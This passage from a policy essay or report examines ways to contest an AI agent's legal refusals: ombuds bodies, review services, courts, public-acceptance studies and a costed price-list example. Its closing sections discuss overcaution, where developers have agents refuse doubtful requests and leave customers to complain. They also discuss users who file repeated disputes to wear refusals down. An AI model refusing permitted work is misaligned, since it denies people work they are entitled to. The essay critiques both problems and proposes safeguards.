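| Declaratory judgment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ombuds office or settlement body | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Legal-review service | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The agent fails the test of authority because a developer can give it the ability to refuse but not the power to settle what a statute means. A developer could improve some of the agent's other scores by publishing its reasons or letting retailers submit their letters, but could not make the agent independent of the developer.

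The inspector general rates only "partly" for independence because it also enforces the law it interprets. Appeals are possible but difficult. The drug company Pfizer challenged an unfavorable opinion in court and lost in 2022. The settlement body's authority is limited because neither side has to obey it, and it often hears only the user. Construction adjudication would pass every test if its decisions were public. The Office of Legal Counsel would score lower than the adjudicators on independence because it works for the president.

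Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because well-written public reasons don't make up for a lack of authority. The tests also matter more for some disputes than others. People might demand a public hearing over an agent that decides who loses a welfare payment, but few would demand one over a $20 purchase.

*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes appeal to a human judge as an important safeguard. It also accepts that AI could handle repetitive small claims in which the parties fill in digital forms. The same arrangement might suit disputes over an agent's refusal to act, with software deciding the routine ones and a person deciding any that the loser appeals.

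### What people accept

Few experiments on public acceptance concern AI agents, so the best evidence comes from hiring and courts. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to each make eight choices between pairs of hypothetical hiring systems. The researchers randomly varied who made the final decision, what a rejected applicant could do about it, and whether the system wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 percent of qualified applicants.

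This is how much each change raised the probability that a job seeker chose a system:

| Change | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 |
| A human looks again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The system explains its decision | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

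The effect of offering an appeal changed by less than five percentage points, a limit the researchers had set in advance, across the range of error rates. This suggests that people didn't want an appeal only to correct mistakes, since it would then have mattered more to them when the system made more mistakes. By analogy, customers might want a way to contest an agent's refusals even if the agent were nearly always right, in which case a more accurate model would not remove the need for one.

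The job seekers' choices were hypothetical, and the descriptions didn't mention how long an appeal took, what it cost or how often it succeeded. Speed probably matters. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who conducted it. A settlement body that takes 65 days may lose much of the goodwill that a right of appeal creates.

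A 1990 study by Allan Lind and colleagues found that people judge a procedure fairer if they can speak, even when it is too late to change the decision. This is a reason to hear the customer, but also to distrust satisfaction surveys, because an ombuds office that listened politely might get good ratings even if it never changed a refusal.

Surveys about courts had results similar to the hiring study's. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2024 American study in which people generally preferred human judges to AI ones, though members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. In a 2018 Pew survey, 42 percent of Americans found it acceptable to use algorithmic risk scores in parole decisions and 56 percent did not. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a 2024 Fathom report in which 84 percent of respondents supported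 guaranteed human oversight of AI.

None of these studies looked at businesses in the retailer's position. A retailer might care more about being able to show its letter to the decision-maker than about whether the decision-maker is human.

### The case for the agent

In the illustration, 9,999 of every 10,000 tasks cause no dispute. Sending even a small share of those to an outside body would delay much useful work for little benefit. The agent is also available when human institutions are not. Politics can determine whether a channel is open. Greenwood reports, for example, that the Senate committee split along party lines when it approved two nominees to the election commission.

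Consistency is another advantage of the agent's own judgment. *Man and machine* (2026) discusses research by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) that compared an algorithm with judges deciding whom to release before trial. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than just the next most dangerous. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did, presumably because it left out some of their random variation. An agent that predicts court rulings might likewise be more consistent than any one judge, because it would forecast what the typical judge would decide.

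But *Man and machine* describes another study in which a risk assessment tool misclassified more defendants than human judges did and produced more false alarms about reoffending. Bail predictions are also easier to check than refused logins, because the court can see whether the defendant returns.

The agent's advantage is probably largest on routine questions with clear answers, such as a filing deadline or a numerical limit. It is smaller when the answer depends on a vague standard or on facts the principal has left out. The agents tested in 2025 often acted unlawfully even when the rules were clear, so the case for relying on agents depends partly on newer ones checking the facts more carefully.

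### The price list at three deadlines

The best option for the customer depends on when she needs the prices. As before, the list is worth $10,000, an unlawful login would do $50,000 of harm, and the agent thinks the login is 70 percent likely to be lawful. We also assume there are too many prices to copy by hand.

**With one hour to decide**, only the agent can answer in time. A duty judge could in principle respond within hours but would not take a case about shop prices. The agent should hold off on logging in, because at these figures the average loss from refusing is smaller than from acting. It should tell her immediately, so she can spend the hour copying the few prices she needs most.

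With one month available, a legal-review service would be best if one existed for agents and the retailer had to accept its decisions. At the $3,000 fee considered earlier, it would leave her $2,900 better off than a refusal. An advisory opinion would arrive too late, and a settlement body might never decide the legal question.

Since no such service exists, her best choice today is probably to consult a lawyer. If the lawyer charged $2,000 and were wrong 15 percent of the time, she would still be $1,700 better off. This figure is somewhat optimistic because the advice would not bind the retailer, which could sue her even if the lawyer was right.

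With **one year**, a court might be fast enough, especially if she and the retailer agree on the facts. But for one list, a lawsuit would still cost far more than it could save, so the cheaper options from the one-month case remain better. A deployer whose customers will keep asking for such lists should go to court, because only a judgment binds the retailer and may persuade other judges.

If she could copy the whole list by hand for $2,000 worth of her time, neither the service nor the lawyer would be worth paying for, whatever the deadline.

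These options can also be used in sequence, and each decision should stand only until a better one replaces it. For example, the agent can refuse provisionally in the first minute, a review service can replace that refusal with its own decision within a month, and a court can correct that decision a year later.

### Filing disputes to wear down refusals

A user who wants an agent to do something unlawful might keep filing disputes until a reviewer makes a mistake. If each reviewer wrongly approves an unlawful act 5 percent of the time and the errors are unrelated, ten filings give the user a 40 percent chance of at least one approval, and twenty give a 64 percent chance. A service can prevent this by treating repeated filings about the same act as one question and reopening it only for a new fact or a change in the law.

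She might also win by making refusals expensive. Suppose the deployer pays $500 for each dispute and a user threatens to file twenty. The deployer could save $10,000 by giving in, and might do so even if it thought the refusal was correct. AI makes the threat more credible because it can write twenty different complaints in a few minutes. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* raises the related worry that parties who understand AI could gain an unfair advantage over those who don't. If easier filing raised the rate from one dispute in 10,000 tasks to one in 1,000, the service would face 365,000 disputes a year.

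A small deposit, returned unless the user clearly acted in bad faith, would discourage mass filing. It would also discourage some honest users with small tasks, so the service should waive it for people who can't afford it. The number of filings is weak evidence of bad faith, because a user who disputes refusals at twenty shops may have a good complaint against each one.

Third parties can also misuse the process. If an agent holds the disputed step while it waits for an answer, a retailer could file an objection to keep agents out for 28 days, then file another. The service should allow one hold for each question and let the hold lapse if the deadline passes without an answer, unless the step is irreversible or probably a crime.

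### Refusing too much because someone else will decide

An outside channel could also make developers too cautious. A developer may be sued over an unlawful login, while a wrongful refusal mostly harms the customer. Once a review service exists, the developer can refuse every doubtful request and tell customers to complain to the service. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that some models already tend to be overcautious.

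The service would repair little of the damage, because most people don't complain. Suppose a developer's new policy causes 1,000 wrongful refusals a day, one in ten customers disputes the refusal, and the service decides 95 percent of those disputes correctly. The service would then correct 95 refusals a day and leave 905 in place.

Charging the developer for each refusal the service overturns would help, as long as the developer also remains liable for unlawful acts. Otherwise the charge would push the developer toward letting its agents do whatever customers ask. The service could also examine a random sample of undisputed refusals, which would catch a developer that relies on customers not complaining.

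A developer could still avoid an unwelcome precedent by giving in to each customer who complains and refusing everyone else. Platforms already reverse many decisions before a settlement body rules on them, though often for innocent reasons. A service for agents should record these concessions. If a developer reversed the same refusal fifty times, the service could consider the question without waiting for another complaint, with the retailer present, and publish an answer for the customers who never complained.
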